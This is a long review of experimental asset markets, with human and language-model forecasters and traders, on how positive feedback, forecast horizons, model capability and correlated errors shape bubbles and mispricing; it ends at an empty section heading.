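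The working paper *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2004) reports on 78 participants who forecast prices in groups of six for 50 periods. In the six groups with negative feedback, prices swung widely at first, but in most groups the swings died out well before the tenth period, and the price then stayed very close to 60. Members of the seven groups with positive feedback agreed much sooner, usually after a single period, but the price they agreed on was rarely 60. In most of these groups the price moved slowly above and below 60 in shrinking swings. In two groups it seemed to stay above 60, with no clear sign of converging.

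Almost everyone in both kinds of market earned close to the maximum. People in the positive-feedback groups forecast the price accurately, even though the price itself was wrong.

Those slow swings are about what trend following would produce. If everyone forecasts one period ahead and expects the last change to repeat, the price takes about 29 periods to complete a swing, and the swings shrink by about 2 per cent a period. The 2008 market has the same α, but its participants forecast two periods ahead, so the same belief meant adding the last change twice, which makes the price explosive. The extra period between the forecast and the price may account for much of the difference between mild mispricing and a bubble of fifteen times value. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since neither experiment varied the delay on its own.

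The calm under negative feedback also depended on how participants forecast. If all six had repeated the last price, the swings would have shrunk by only 5 per cent a period. But Colucci and Valori (2014), in *A model of expectations*, quote the 2009 article as finding that forecasts in these markets typically lay between the last price and the equilibrium. If everyone forecasts the midpoint, the gap between the price and the equilibrium more than halves each period.

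### How people agree without talking

With positive feedback, forecasters earn more when they agree. Under the rules of the 2008 market, six people who all forecast 80 would produce a price of about 79 and each earn 98 per cent of the maximum. If one of them works out that the fundamental value is 60 and forecasts that instead, the price falls only to about 76, so that person misses by about 16 and earns nothing.

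With negative feedback, five forecasts of 80 and one of 60 produce a price of about 44. All six forecasts are much too high, but the forecast of 60 is the closest, so nobody has a reason to stay with the majority.

Participants don't need to see each other's forecasts for this to work. They all see the same prices, and under positive feedback the price is close to the group's average forecast, so anyone who moves their forecast towards the price also moves it towards that average.

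In *Evolutionary Selection of Individual Expectations and Aggregate Outcomes in Asset Pricing Experiments*, Anufriev and Hommes (2012) modelled the process with agents who switch towards whichever simple rule has recently forecast best. One adaptive rule moves the forecast part of the way towards the latest price, while a strong trend rule adds 1.3 times the last price change to the latest price. The same model reproduces the slow convergence, lasting oscillations and dampened oscillations that had appeared in laboratory markets run under identical rules.

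Anufriev, Hommes and a third economist, Philipse, then applied the idea to the matched markets. Under negative feedback the adaptive rule comes to dominate, because trend followers who expect a rise help to cause a fall. Under positive feedback the trend rule wins, because the rise its users expect mostly happens. The fit is good, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the economists chose the set of rules after seeing how people in these experiments had forecast. The model therefore explains which rule wins better than it explains where the rules come from.

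### Larger groups and real trading

In a group of six, one eccentric forecaster can move the price. If people's errors were independent, the average error of a hundred people would be about a quarter as large as that of six. Hommes, Kopányi-Peuker and Sonnemans (2019), in *Bubbles, crashes and information contagion in large-group asset market experiments*, tested this by linking laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia to form six markets of 92 to 104 people each. Two markets still had bubbles, in which the price rose to more than ten times the fundamental value and kept growing until it hit the cap, while three were fairly stable.

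The sixth had a bubble that ended early, apparently because of the news. Whenever the price was more than three times the fundamental value, each participant had a 25 per cent chance of seeing a news message that experts considered the market overvalued. People who saw the message raised their forecasts by less than people in the same market who did not see it. Eight of the smaller markets, which had six people each, had a growing bubble, and the message affected the price in six of those eight.

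The large groups also show more clearly how agreement forms and breaks down. Forecasts start far apart and quickly converge, often on a price other than the fundamental value. A few chance price rises then lead participants to extrapolate the trend. Hommes and colleagues found that disagreement grows gradually during the bubble, peaks after the crash and stays high, perhaps because participants no longer know which forecasting rule to trust.

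Bubbles also form in laboratory markets when people do the trading themselves instead of leaving it to a computer. Bao, Hommes and Makarewicz (2014), in *Bubble Formation and (In)Efficient Markets in Learning-to-Forecast and -Optimise Experiments*, ran eight markets in which people only forecast and a computer traded, eight in which people chose how much to buy or sell, and eight in which they did both. The price strayed from its fundamental value in all three versions, and it strayed further when people traded for themselves, so the forecast-only design, if anything, understates how unstable markets are. In one market where people did both, the price reached almost 3.5 times the fundamental value.

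### Forecasting further ahead

Evans, Hommes and colleagues (2022), in *Are long-horizon expectations (de-)stabilizing?*, weakened the feedback by asking people to forecast further ahead. The asset was a chicken that laid a fixed number of eggs each period. Each period, avian flu had a 5 per cent chance of killing all the chickens and ending the market. Some participants forecast the next price and others the average price over the next ten periods, and a computer traded for each person based on their forecast and horizon. The experiment had 240 participants, in groups of ten, and ran 63 markets.

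If everyone forecasts the average price over the next T periods, the feedback coefficient is

α = T(1 − β)βᵀ / (1 − βᵀ)

where β is the chance that the market survives each period, here 0.95. This gives 0.95 for a horizon of one period and about 0.75 for ten. Roughly speaking, a price gain that lies far ahead is worth less today, and the owner collects many eggs in the meantime.

The table lists the four versions of the market. The third column applies the formula α/(1 − α) to a shared, lasting forecast error of 1. Mispricing is the average distance between the price and the fundamental value, as a percentage of that value.

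| Share forecasting ten periods ahead | α | Price shift from a shared error of 1 | Mispricing compared with the bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 19 | 56 points higher |
| 30 per cent | 0.86 | 6.1 | 11 points higher |
| 50 per cent | 0.82 | 4.5 | 1 point lower (not significant) |
| All | 0.75 | 2.9 | – |

Fewer than half the markets moved towards the fundamental value when everyone forecast one period ahead, while all except one did when everyone forecast ten periods ahead. In a group of ten, the first three long-horizon forecasters produced most of this improvement, and five were enough to produce all of it.

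The weaker feedback was only part of the reason, because the two groups also forecast differently. The forecasts of 56 per cent of short-horizon participants were consistent with trend following, while more than a third of long-horizon participants forecast adaptively. The same contrast appeared in the mixed markets, where both groups faced the same prices. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two effects are hard to separate across the whole experiment.

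Long-horizon forecasters also disagreed more with one another. In the evenly mixed markets, their forecasts were nearly three times as spread out as those of the short-horizon forecasters. Evans and colleagues think this disagreement helped by keeping people from all following the same trend.

Experience did not eliminate the bubbles. Groups went through several markets in a row, and in some short-horizon groups the mispricing grew from one market to the next. Opening prices also correlated with prices at the end of the previous market (0.66), although each new market had a different fundamental value to which the old price was irrelevant.

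### When people follow an irrelevant announcement

Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna (2018), in *Are Sunspots Learnable?*, tested whether people would follow a signal with no bearing on the outcome. Each of six participants ran a firm and forecast how many workers the other firms would employ on average. Firms were more productive when the others employed more people, so employment could sustain itself at either 6.25 or 16 workers per firm. Both of these equilibria are E-stable, but a third, at about 12.5, is not.

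At the start of each period, participants saw an on-screen message forecasting either low or high employment. They had read in the instructions that the messages were random and that the experimenters knew no better than anyone else. But before the session, they went through six practice periods in which the experimenters secretly set employment to match the message.

The groups then played 50 periods. In six sessions participants earned their firm's profit, and in the other six they earned more for accurate forecasts. The groups in four of the profit sessions and five of the accuracy sessions followed the announcements, though some of the profit groups did so loosely. Each firm made 8 a period at high employment and 3.125 at low employment. Given the announcements' probabilities, following them perfectly would earn about 6 a period on average, so the groups paid by profit would have earned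 more if everyone had ignored the announcements and kept employment high.

In the three exceptions, participants stopped responding to the message and employment settled near one equilibrium, low in two cases and high in one. Arifovic and colleagues attribute this partly to how many people had to change their forecasts together. Forecasting high employment paid better than forecasting low only if at least five of the six participants did it. In one profit session, only two or three participants responded to a long run of "high" messages, so forecasting low was more profitable, and eventually the whole group settled at the low level. Some participants may also have based their forecasts on past employment alone.

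People can therefore sustain a sunspot, but the practice periods in this experiment helped by teaching everyone the same meaning for the message. In an older experiment that Arifovic and colleagues describe, an irrelevant signal did not produce cycles in prices until participants had seen the signal and prices move together in training. In Duffy and Fisher's experiment, the trading rules also mattered. Sunspots appeared in every session where buyers and sellers submitted sealed orders to a single auction, but in fewer than half of those with continuous trading. Arifovic and colleagues' sunspot switches between two stable equilibria, so their result doesn't extend directly to an asset market that has only one.

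### Less time, and knowing about the feedback

In *Time pressure reduces financial bubbles*, Anufriev, Neunhoeffer and Tuinstra (2024) studied a market much like the one from 2008 and found that prices varied less and stayed closer to the fundamental value when forecasters were under time pressure. People in a hurry tended to forecast from the last price alone, while people with more time extrapolated trends.

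The effect was strongest in the first 50 of about 150 periods. Without time pressure, bubbles became rarer and smaller over the session, though they sometimes came back. Under time pressure, bubbles occasionally appeared late, perhaps because participants had become used to the pace and learned to extrapolate. The market also contained programmed traders who always expected the fundamental value, but they had less than 5 per cent of the weight even when the price was double that value.

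The result may not hold for every kind of market. Anufriev and colleagues cite an experiment by Ferri and others, in which people traded an asset directly and time pressure made prices more volatile.

Knowing about the feedback can also change forecasts. In *Overreaction in Expectations with Endogenous Feedback*, Linta (2026) asked people to forecast a series of numbers for 45 periods. For some, their forecasts did not affect the series. For others, a rise of 1 in the group's average forecast lowered the next number by 0.5, and the instructions stated the direction of this effect. Both groups overreacted to recent numbers, but the second group did so less.

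In Linta's model, this improvement occurs only if people take the feedback into account. Forecasters who ignored it would appear to overreact more. But the main comparison changes the feedback and the instructions together, so the argument that awareness helps depends largely on the model. That argument is also about awareness of the group's effect rather than one's own. In the chicken market, some participants seemed aware of their own effect. They reported forecasting low on purpose to bring the price down, because a bubble was reducing their earnings. Evans and colleagues suggest this as one reason why bubbles there usually burst before reaching the cap. One person could realistically use this strategy in a group of ten, but not in a group of a hundred.

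### What carries over to AI agents

These participants had no common training and couldn't communicate, yet under positive feedback their forecasts converged within a few periods. The pricing formula and the reward for accuracy caused the convergence, and they should have the same effect on any AI agents that adjust their forecasts after seeing their errors. Putting agents on different models may therefore not keep their forecasts different for long. The error correlation ρ in the earlier formulas may come partly from the market itself.

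The result on horizons applies partly to AI agents. The fall in α from 0.95 to 0.75 follows from how the computer traded on a ten-period forecast, so it would be the same if an AI agent supplied the forecast. The human forecasters also moved away from trend following at the longer horizon, but a language model might extrapolate just as readily over ten periods as over one.

Other human results are harder to transfer to language models. Hurried people simplify because their attention is limited, and the experiment does not show whether a language model with less room to reason would drop the same rule. Participants in the sunspot experiment learned what the message meant from six practice periods, whereas a language model may already have an interpretation from its training data, and every copy may have the same one.

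Of the laboratory results, quick convergence under negative feedback is the least safe to assume for AI agents. It happened among people who began with different forecasts and adjusted them only part of the way towards each new price. If copies of a model all forecast the last price, the price would swing around the same equilibrium for dozens of periods.

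## Laboratory markets with language-model forecasters

In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) repeated the matched markets of Heemeijer and colleagues with six copies of one model in place of six people, to see how language models behave under positive and negative feedback. They used November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations behind the best models.

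With negative feedback, people had usually reached the equilibrium price of 60 within ten periods. GPT-4 agents took 10 to 15 periods. GPT-3.5 agents took about 25, and their swings sometimes grew before they faded. Both models still converged faster than they would have by repeating the last price. If all six agents had done that, about 30 per cent of the initial gap between the price and 60 would have remained after 25 periods.

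With positive feedback, GPT-4 agents soon settled on a price slightly above 60, while GPT-3.5 agents produced large, slow swings and didn't converge. The economists also estimated how much of the last price change each forecaster added to its forecast. For people, the average was 0.67 with positive feedback and zero with negative feedback. GPT-4's averages were close to both figures, while GPT-3.5 extrapolated more than people did under positive feedback. Copies of a model differed less in their forecasting rules than people did.

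The results depended heavily on a setting the study calls memory, which is the number of its own earlier answers an agent can reread. Every agent always saw the full price history. GPT-4 agents converged in both markets when they could reread three or five earlier answers, but in neither when they could reread only one. Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, mattered less. Whoever sets up the agents can therefore unintentionally determine whether their market converges.

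Seeing more of the past doesn't always help, though. *When Machines Meet Each Other* (2025) describes an experiment in which language models played a game whose outcome depended on what players expected of one another. The agents got partway to equilibrium in simple conditions but departed from it systematically when past outcomes were introduced.

Random differences between copies can also end a boom. In one GPT-3.5 market, the price climbed until period 39, when one agent lowered its forecast by 2.5. The agent still predicted a rise in its written reasoning, so the lower number was probably caused by the high sampling temperature. The price stopped rising, and over the next few periods the other agents began to forecast a fall.

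### Markets in which the agents trade

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) gave language models money and shares instead of asking only for forecasts. Each model market had 20 copies of one model and lasted 30 periods. Each period, a share paid 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability and cash earned 5 per cent. The experimenters bought back every share for 14 at the end. A share's fundamental value was therefore 14 throughout (the average payment of 0.7 divided by 0.05). The study included three markets for each of six models, all from 2024 or earlier, and 19 markets with people.

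The table gives the typical distance between the price and the fundamental value, which is the square root of the study's mean squared error.

| Traders | Typical distance from 14 |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 |
| People | 20.7 |

Henning and colleagues conclude that language models generally trade close to fundamental value. The models were generally closer to it than people were, but GPT-3.5's typical error was still more than a third of the asset's value. Its prices kept rising without a crash, while Grok-2's rose and then crashed. Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below the fundamental value of 14 for a time, further below than any of the human markets.

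The study also ran three "Battle Royale" markets, each with four copies of each of the six models. Prices stayed near 14 in two of them. The third had a bubble, though a smaller one than people typically produce. Three runs are too few to tell whether mixing the models caused the bubble.

A later paper, *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026), suggests that a model that keeps prices steady in one market may not do so in a slightly different one. It tested fourteen models in nearly the same market, shortened to 20 periods. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which were in both studies, the typical distances from 14 were 4.3 and 5.3, about six times as large as before, even though the new prompt stated that the fundamental value was exactly 14 at all times. The prompts differed in other ways too, and neither study isolates the cause.

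Models from the same developer may also trade differently, even when their names are similar. The typical distance was 10.7 in markets of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.2 in markets of its successor, Llama 3.3 70B.

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tested language models in a double auction, a simple laboratory market in which buyers and sellers both make offers. The models' markets converged to equilibrium less well than human markets.

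### Fifteen models in a bubble-prone market

The most thorough study so far is by Saxena and colleagues, published in April 2026. They reran the 2008 laboratory market in which five of six human groups had produced a bubble, this time with fifteen language models, each market using six copies of one model. The models ranged from small ones that a researcher can run locally to Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini, which were recent at the time and are now roughly a year behind.

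Each agent could reread its last two answers and had to justify every forecast in writing. Saxena and colleagues counted a run as a bubble if the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value of 60, for at least three periods in a row.

| Forecasters | Runs | Runs with a bubble | Average peak, as a multiple of 60 | Periods for the price to halve after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMO-Think | 17 | 100% | 15.9 | 6.8 |
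| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 15.3 | 8.6 |
| o3-mini | 6 | 100% | 15.2 | 13.7 |
| o3 | 6 | 100% | 13.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Ten other models | 6 to 20 each | 0% | 1.0 to 1.6 | – |
| People | 6 | 83% | 13.2 | 3.2 |

Of the ten models whose markets had no bubbles, three kept the price at or near the fundamental value of 60. Gemini-3-Flash agents forecast exactly 60 every time, Gemini-2.5-Flash agents almost always did, and the price in GPT-5 Mini's markets peaked on average only 2 per cent above 60. The other seven models did not forecast well. GPT-4o Mini's price, for example, averaged 26 per cent above the fundamental value. For each of the seven, at least 79 per cent of agents made forecasts with a statistically detectable bias.

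The heights of the largest bubbles reflect the experiment's cap on forecasts more than the models' behavior. The cap of 1,000 keeps the price at or below 955, which is 15.9 times the fundamental value. OLMO-Think's average peak was at that limit. The experiment can't show how far the price would have risen without a cap, or whether the bubble would have burst on its own.

Some evidence from other designs also suggests that newer models can steady a market. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) finds that prices in simulated single-model markets follow fundamental value more closely as language models replace traders who buy and sell at random.

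### Why middling models are the most prone

Saxena and colleagues attribute the pattern to a model's capability and how aggressively it extrapolates. A weak model can't project an accelerating rise. A strong one calculates the fundamental value and forecasts 60. A model in between can fit a curve to past prices but often doesn't calculate the fundamental value.

The researchers measured each model's capability by averaging its scores on three tests of mathematics, science and reasoning. They measured aggressiveness by showing every model the same gently accelerating series of prices and asking for a forecast. Most of the models that formed bubbles had middling test scores and made high forecasts.

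An experiment on Qwen3-14B, which can be set to reason at length before it answers, gives more direct evidence. Bubbles formed in all 20 runs with this reasoning on and in none of the 40 with it off. The researchers then left it off but told the agents to look for quadratic, exponential and similar trends, and bubbles formed in 52 per cent of another 40 runs. Extra reasoning had the same effect on this model as extra time had on people in the experiment on time pressure, though it might instead lead a more capable model to the fundamental value.

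A slightly more competent model might also start forming bubbles simply because it has understood the instructions. Trend followers in this market make the price explode when they allow for the two-period delay and add the last price change twice. If they overlooked the delay and added the change only once, the swings would slowly die out. Saxena and colleagues didn't test this possibility.

Their own account also needs some caution, since they fitted it to fifteen models after seeing the results. It doesn't neatly fit GPT-4.1, whose agents often reasoned about curved trends but toned down their forecasts as the price rose, and no bubble formed.

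Another possibility is that the strongest models' training data included descriptions of the experiment. When Saxena and colleagues gave the models the experiment's instructions, o3, Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 could name the original paper. Gemini-2.5-Flash couldn't, but it described the main finding. The other ten models showed no sign of recognizing the experiment.

Recognition alone doesn't explain the results, because o3 always formed bubbles and the other four never did. None of the models guessed that prices had come close to 1,000, and most guesses were between 100 and 300. Still, all three models that held the price near 60 recognized either the experiment or its result, so their stable prices are weak evidence of how they would price an unfamiliar asset, especially one whose value can't be calculated with a single division.

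### Six different models in one market

Saxena and colleagues then built a mixed market with one agent from each of six models. On their own, Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think always form bubbles, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini hold the price near 60, and R1-Llama and Gemma do neither. In 50 runs that differed only in their random elements, the market produced almost every kind of outcome:

| Outcome | Share of runs |
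|---|---|
| Bubble, with large swings only in the first half | 30% |
| Bubble, with large swings only in the second half | 12% |
| Bubble, with large swings throughout | 10% |
| No bubble, but noticeable swings | 18% |
| No bubble and little movement | 30% |

Bubbles formed in 52 per cent of runs, although only two of the six models produce them when used alone. In some runs the price stayed fairly stable for 25 periods before it rose sharply.

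High temperature doesn't seem to cause this variety. When the researchers lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3, bubbles still formed in 11 of 20 runs, though none formed late.

Two trend followers can't produce such a bubble if the other agents keep forecasting 60. If some of the six agents forecast the last price plus twice the last price change, and the rest always forecast 60, price swings die out with up to three trend followers and grow with four or more. The two bubble-forming models might extrapolate more steeply, but even if four agents had forecast the maximum of 1,000, two agents at 60 would have kept the price below about 660. Prices in the experiment went well above that, so at least one of the two steady models must have moved away from 60.

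The agents' errors also became partly alike. Saxena and colleagues split the average squared error into a part from disagreement between agents and a part from error in the average forecast. The second part made up 41 per cent of the total in the mixed market, compared with the roughly 17 per cent expected for six agents with unrelated errors of equal size. By the formula in the section on diverse forecasters, 41 per cent corresponds to an error correlation ρ of about 0.3. The conversion is rough because the six models' errors weren't equally large, but it supports the earlier suggestion that a market can itself make different forecasters' errors more alike.

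### A capable model among trend followers

To see how a steady model changes its behavior, the researchers put one agent running on Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5 Mini into a market with five Qwen3-14B agents. Both models began by forecasting 60, then switched to following the trend because their initial forecasts earned little. An agent could earn at most 1,300 points per period.

| Market | Sixth agent's earnings per period | Qwen3-14B agents' earnings per period | Periods from start of bubble to peak | Periods for the price to halve |
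|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six Qwen3-14B | – | – | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Five Qwen3-14B and Gemini-3-Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Five Qwen3-14B and GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 405.8 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

GPT-5 Mini gradually moved from mixing the fundamental value with the trend to relying on the trend alone, which slowed the bubble. Gemini-3-Flash soon began to base its forecasts on what it expected the other agents to forecast. It earned more than the Qwen agents around it, and the bubbles in its markets rose and burst faster. Its justifications sometimes referred to the pricing formula, which nobody had given it, so knowledge of the published experiment may have contributed to its success.

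Neither model prevented any bubbles. One agent that kept forecasting 60 would have made little difference. If the other five forecast 1,000, the price would still be about 806, and the agent forecasting 60 would earn nothing.

An agent that tries to maximize its earnings thus has a reason to join a trend it knows is mistaken, as the clever farmer did in the first section when feedback was positive. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) reaches a similar result in a theoretical model where rational traders profit only by trading ahead of the herd. They never gain by trading against it unless something external anchors the price.

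Gemini-3-Flash held the price at 60 when every other agent was a copy that did the same, but it made bubbles sharper when the other agents followed trends. Its behavior in a single-model market was therefore a poor guide to its behavior among other models, which weakens the case for relying on capable models to steady a market.

### How the agents extrapolate, and what instructions change

In experiments on people, those who forecast ten periods ahead followed trends less than those who forecast one period ahead. Ouyang and Sui asked their language-model trading agents for forecasts at several horizons, and there was no sign of this pattern. After a price rise of 1 per cent in the latest period, agents raised their forecast of the current period's return by about 0.12 percentage points and their forecast of the total return over ten periods by about 0.44. These figures pool all fourteen models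 and control for lasting differences between agents, rounds and simulations. A longer horizon may still weaken the feedback from forecasts to prices, but it would not stop these models from extrapolating.

The agents also acted readily on their forecasts. Ouyang and Sui contrast this with surveys of human investors, whose expectations only weakly affect what they buy. A language model's orders may match its forecast so closely because the forecast becomes part of the text it works from when it writes them. Forecasts influence the price more when traders act on them more fully.

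Some agents overpaid as part of a plan to resell. Ouyang and Sui used a DeepSeek model to score the agents' written plans and reflections for twenty patterns of thought. The score for riding a bubble and selling to later buyers rose by about 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the price was above 14.

The researchers then changed the instructions of every agent in the market at once. For each of the twenty patterns, they wrote one prompt to strengthen it and another to weaken it. The table shows some of the results, which appear to be average prices. The figure for the unaltered market was 16.96, compared with a fundamental value of 14.

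| Pattern | Prompt strengthens it | Prompt weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Following price momentum | 22.28 | 15.44 |
| Believing in a "new era" | 22.53 | 14.91 |
| Extrapolating instead of using an anchor | 20.15 | 14.73 |
| Loss aversion | 14.09 | 16.80 |

All twenty weakening prompts lowered the price, but only eight or nine of the reductions were clearly larger than chance would explain. Ouyang and Sui describe the successful prompts as a way to correct the agents' biases. But the prompt that brought the price closest to 14 strengthened a bias, loss aversion (last row of the table). The prompts may work by making agents less willing to buy, whether or not their reasoning improves.

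In the experiment, telling every agent to chase momentum raised the price by about 5.3, nearly twice the amount by which it had exceeded 14 without that instruction. Firms that use different models but copy the same popular prompt could make a similar shared error.

Instructions were less effective with real stock data. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o twelve weeks of returns for ten unnamed stocks and asked it to rank them by likely return the following week. They did this for 1,283 groups of stocks from a forecasting contest that people had entered. GPT-4o favored recent winners, but weekly returns on individual stocks tend to reverse, so its rankings were worse than random overall.

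GPT-4o made the same mistake with price charts, the whole American stock market and artificial data in which rises tended to precede falls. Asking GPT-4o to reflect on a well-known study of investors' extrapolation and then rewrite its own instructions was the most successful change to the prompt, but it reduced the extrapolation by only about 30 per cent.

The contrast with Ouyang and Sui's prompts probably arises partly because their weakening prompts could direct agents to a fundamental value that the instructions had already stated. A list of past returns contains no such value, so GPT-4o had little to use except the returns. Forecasting most real assets is closer to this situation than to trading a laboratory share worth exactly 14.

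Using models from different developers wouldn't have helped much either. For the stock market as a whole, GPT-4o's forecasts had a correlation of 0.74 with those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.67 with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Good forecasts can also be highly correlated, but these three models shared a tendency to extrapolate, putting the most weight on recent returns.

### Does sameness make a market predictable?

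In the experiments of Saxena and colleagues, fourteen of the fifteen single-model markets formed a bubble either in every run or in none, while the six-model market formed one in about half of its runs. These results do not establish that, in general, using a single model makes outcomes repeatable or that mixing models makes them unpredictable.

Gemini-3-Flash agents always made identical forecasts, but copies of the other models sometimes disagreed with one another. These disagreements rarely changed whether a bubble formed, probably because the copies shared a general method and their random deviations partly canceled out.

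Some of the apparent regularity may come from small samples, since most of the commercial models had only six runs. A model that formed bubbles 39 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance of showing none in six runs. With 20 runs, a model with a 14 per cent bubble rate would have the same chance of showing none. For the three steadiest models, the prices are better evidence than the bubble count, because they never came close to a bubble. The evidence is weaker for o3 and o3-mini, which each formed a bubble in all six runs.

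Runs with the same model can also end differently. Bubbles formed in 6 of 15 runs with Qwen3-32B. With Qwen3-14B, they formed in every run except two of the five with a low temperature and a longer memory.

Mixed markets can also give the same outcome repeatedly. Every run with five Qwen3-14B agents and one other model ended in a bubble. Saxena and colleagues therefore conclude only that some mixed markets give varied outcomes, and they had just one example of such a market.

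A plausible explanation is that outcomes vary when a market is close to a tipping point. Five strong trend followers among six agents put a market well past that point, and six agents that always forecast 60 keep it well short. The six-model market had two committed trend followers and four agents that might join them, so small chance differences early on could decide the result. On this view, Qwen3-32B is a single model that happens to put a market near the tipping point. Mixing models matters because it can bring a market close to that point from either side.

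Ouyang and Sui's two-model markets are consistent with this. Six of their fourteen models kept the price very close to 14 when alone, and five of those six had larger errors in mixed markets. Of the five models with the largest errors alone, four had smaller errors when mixed. The published averages don't show how much the outcome varied from run to run, so they can't confirm that mixing also made markets less predictable.

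Repeatable results are useful only to someone who has tested the right model in the right conditions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o looked safe in one trading experiment and much less safe in another that was almost the same. Without such a test, a regulator who knows that one model dominates a market can't predict whether the market will be calm. If the same model dominates many markets, they may all stay calm or all have bubbles at once, whereas about half of separate mixed markets like the one above might have bubbles.

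These results all concern positive feedback. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues tested negative feedback only with models from 2023, so it is unclear whether newer models would settle faster or overshoot together.

The agents also had no real money at stake. Their prompts promised earnings for accurate forecasts or good trades, but only the human participants were paid. Saxena and colleagues mention a contest in which six language models each traded $10,000 in real markets. Those sums are far too small to move prices, so the contest can't show what happens when the agents' own forecasts drive the market. Ouyang and Sui point out that many commercial trading systems use reinforcement learning or specially trained models instead of a general language model with a prompt, so those systems may behave differently.

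## How similar AI traders are, and what happens when they err together

Mixing models reduces a market's average error only if the models make different mistakes. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross and four colleagues measured how similarly language models trade. They then simulated markets in which every AI trader read the same false commentary.

### Measuring similarity between traders

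Traders who all buy an underpriced asset may simply all be right. To set such agreement aside, Ross and colleagues split each order into two parts:

order = λ × (fundamental value − price) + remainder

The first part responds to the price gap and pushes the price towards fundamental value. The number λ is the trader's gap sensitivity. The remainder is everything else, such as a reaction to a recent trend. Like forecast errors, remainders largely cancel out unless they are correlated.

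Seven language models each responded to 64 scenarios, which varied the price gap, recent momentum, volatility and analysts' views. The researchers averaged each model's five answers to each scenario and estimated each model's λ. They then calculated how closely each pair of models' remainders moved together.

Pairs of more capable models had more similar remainders. Ross and colleagues predicted each pair's correlation from its average capability and whether both models came from the same company. These two factors explained 47.5 per cent of the variation between pairs when capability was measured by users' votes on Chatbot Arena, and 58.0 per cent when it was measured by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Capability was a significant predictor both times, but sharing a company was not.

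A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021, and averaging any number of models would leave a variance of at least 0.010. The variance formula in the section on diverse forecasters then gives an average correlation of about 0.48. Averaging an unlimited number of such models would reduce the variance about as much as averaging two independent ones. Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more companies doesn't address the main cause of correlated failures.

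The evidence for this is weaker than the count of 21 pairs suggests. Each model appears in six pairs, so one unusual model affects more than a quarter of the data, and the regression uses only seven capability scores. The evidence for the result on companies is even weaker. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, and any seven of them include only three same-company pairs, so a moderate effect of sharing a company could easily go unnoticed.

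Some of the link with capability might arise because more capable models answer more consistently. If two weak models reacted to volatility in exactly the same way, but half the variance of each remainder came from erratic answers, their remainders would have a correlation of only 0.5. Two consistent models with the same reaction would have a correlation of 1. Averaging five answers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The weak models would be no safer in a large market, because the random part averages out across many copies and the shared reaction remains.

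A remainder isn't necessarily a mistake, either. Buying less when volatility is high may be sensible, and models that all do so will have correlated remainders.

Even if correlation does rise with capability, risk may not, because it also depends on the size of the remainders, which may be smaller in better models. If the correlation rose from 0.4 to 0.6 while the variance of each remainder halved, the variance that never averages out would fall by a quarter. The paper relates capability to the correlation but not to that variance.

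### Accurate information and false commentary

In their simulated markets, Ross and colleagues set the fundamental value at 100, raised it to 120 in round 33 and cut it to 90 in round 66 of 100. Each market contained noise traders, who buy and sell at random, and copies of one language model. The AI traders saw recent prices, their own holdings and a noisy estimate of the fundamental value. After each round, the price moved by δ times the net purchases per trader, where δ measures how strongly orders affect the price.

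When information was accurate, prices followed fundamental value more closely as AI traders replaced noise traders, although the paper notes that peak instability increased. The table shows markets with only AI traders.

| Model | Gap sensitivity (λ) | Remaining pricing error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 |

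The most capable of the three models left the largest error because it traded the most cautiously. That ranking may depend on δ, which sets how much orders move the price. If all traders are alike and their remainders are zero, each round multiplies the price gap by 1 − δλ. The gap halves each round when δλ is 0.5, but the price overshoots when δλ is above 1, and the swings grow when it is above 2. In a market with a larger δ, the least cautious model could leave the largest error.

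In the next experiment, every AI trader also read eight comments each round. In some markets, the comments were generic and conflicting. In the others, the traders read in all eight comments that the displayed fair-value signal was 25 to 30 per cent too high and that they should act on a lower estimate.

With generic comments, AI traders kept the price closer to fundamental value than noise traders did. With false comments, pricing errors rose with the share of AI traders, and when all the traders were AIs, the errors were five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. Every order pushed the price in the right direction under generic comments, but under false comments only 68 per cent of orders did so for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

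Ross and colleagues ran each condition five times with accurate information and three times with commentary. Even with only three runs, an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences between models could be. The experiment also partly tests obedience, because the agents were told to trade on the commentary. A trader who followed it exactly would value an asset worth 100 at about 77 to 80, so large errors follow directly from the instruction. Giving the agents the same false estimate without telling them to trade on it would have tested their judgement better.

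The simulations also didn't mix language models, so they can't show whether variety would have helped. The paper's theory suggests it would help only a little, because mixing dilutes the quirks of each model family but not what all the agents share. Apart from false commentary, the main factor the agents shared in these markets was their starting portfolio, so they ran out of cash or shares at similar times whichever model they used.

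### Shared error with little self-reference

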